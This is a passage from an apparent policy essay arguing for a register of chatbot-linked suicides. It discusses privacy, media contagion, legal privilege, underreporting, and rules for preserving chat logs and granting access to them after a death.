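Privacy is the most serious objection. The dead can't consent to anyone reading their chats, and the relatives who appear in them never agreed to it. Removing names may not be enough, because a 15-year-old from a small country who died on a known date is easy to identify. The public record should therefore contain coded fields, short paraphrases and broad age bands, but no full transcript. Even this would offer little protection in the best-known cases, though most of those families have already gone public.

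Publicity can also lead to further deaths. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in 2020 that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after media reports of a celebrity's suicide, and that deaths by the same method rose by about 30% when the reports named it. A chatbot register could also reveal what to type to get past a safeguard. The public version should leave out methods, final messages and any wording that got past a safeguard, though investigators could keep those details in a restricted file. The public version also shouldn't present the death as inevitable or as a reunion. The idea of a reunion is hard to avoid in cases like Sewell Setzer's, where it is part of the evidence.

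Companies would object that every report could become an exhibit in a lawsuit. Saltz and Leibowicz note that legal sensitivity and competition already limit what AI companies share with one another about suicide. The law could provide that a report isn't an admission, as it does for drugs, and could keep the investigators' conclusions out of court. But it shouldn't protect the underlying facts, because a company could then withhold a chat log from a family by attaching it to a safety report.

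A register could also make companies too quick to report users to the police. In Canada, the Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, written by an opponent of the bill, argues that publishing criteria for police notifications would push companies to notify the police more often. This is possible, because a company with few notifications may look careless. Publishing the number of mistaken notifications as well would counter that pressure, because it would make indiscriminate reporting look careless.

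Even a compulsory system would miss many cases. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side-effect reporting and found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported. Chatbot cases could be reported even less often. Coroners could help by routinely asking whether the person had used a chatbot and whether anyone had checked the account.

Readers can't compare counts of deaths across products without user numbers. Companies should have to tell the register how many users they have by age group and country, how many conversations were flagged for suicide or violence, and how often someone reviewed those conversations. These figures would make the most misleading comparisons easier to spot, though the reports still wouldn't measure risk.

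### Who keeps the log, and who may read it?

None of this is much use if the chat log has been deleted. Amaurie Lacey, who died in June 2025, deleted nearly all his chats. OpenAI's usual policy is to erase deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. That May, however, a federal court in a copyright case brought by news publishers had ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users deleted, and the order lasted until September. Any chats Lacey deleted in his last few weeks may therefore have survived, though a court would have to decide whether his family could use them.

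That order also showed the drawback of keeping everything, because it covered deleted chats from vast numbers of people who had nothing to do with the case. Under a narrower rule, a company that learned of a death or serious attempt from a relative, a coroner or the police would have to freeze the account's records within a day or two. It would then keep them for at least two years, the usual time limit for a wrongful death suit in California. This wouldn't recover chats that were already gone. Keeping flagged conversations longer than others would save more of them, but users who knew about it might stop confiding in the chatbot.

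Investigators need the messages and their timestamps, the exact model version, the system prompt, any saved memories, uploaded images, safety filter scores, and a record of which employees looked at the account, so the company should keep all of these. Without the version and the system prompt, nobody can rerun the conversation to see whether a newer model would have replied differently.

Britain has a partial model in a law passed in 2025, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order online services to preserve information about a child's use of them when a coroner is investigating the child's death. Bereaved parents had campaigned for this after struggling to get data from social media companies. It is unclear how far the law covers chatbots, because the underlying rules apply to search engines and services where users share content with one another, and a private conversation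 with a chatbot may be neither. The law also doesn't apply to the deaths of adults, who make up most of the people in the ChatGPT cases.

For now, access to chat logs depends largely on who sues and where. A California judge gave the woman in the stalking case her alleged stalker's logs within days, while Suzanne Adams's estate says OpenAI has refused to produce her son's logs. Parents have a strong claim to the chats of a child who has died, unless there is reason to suspect they were abusing the child. Cases involving adults are more difficult, because the person may have been hiding things from the relatives who later ask for the logs.

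Chatbot companies could let adults choose in advance who may read their chats if they die, as some email and social media services already do. If the person made no choice, a coroner or judge could read the log and release the parts that bear on the death. This would be slower than handing over the whole account, and some families would resent it, but they would get an answer without having to sue.

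Researchers need less detail than families do, because most of their questions call for coded records from many people rather than one person's full conversations. DLA Piper notes that Bill C-34 would let Canada's new commission accredit researchers to use companies' data under confidentiality and security rules. If the bill passes in that form, those researchers might be able to compare conversations that ended safely with those that preceded a death, which lawsuits and news reports don't allow.
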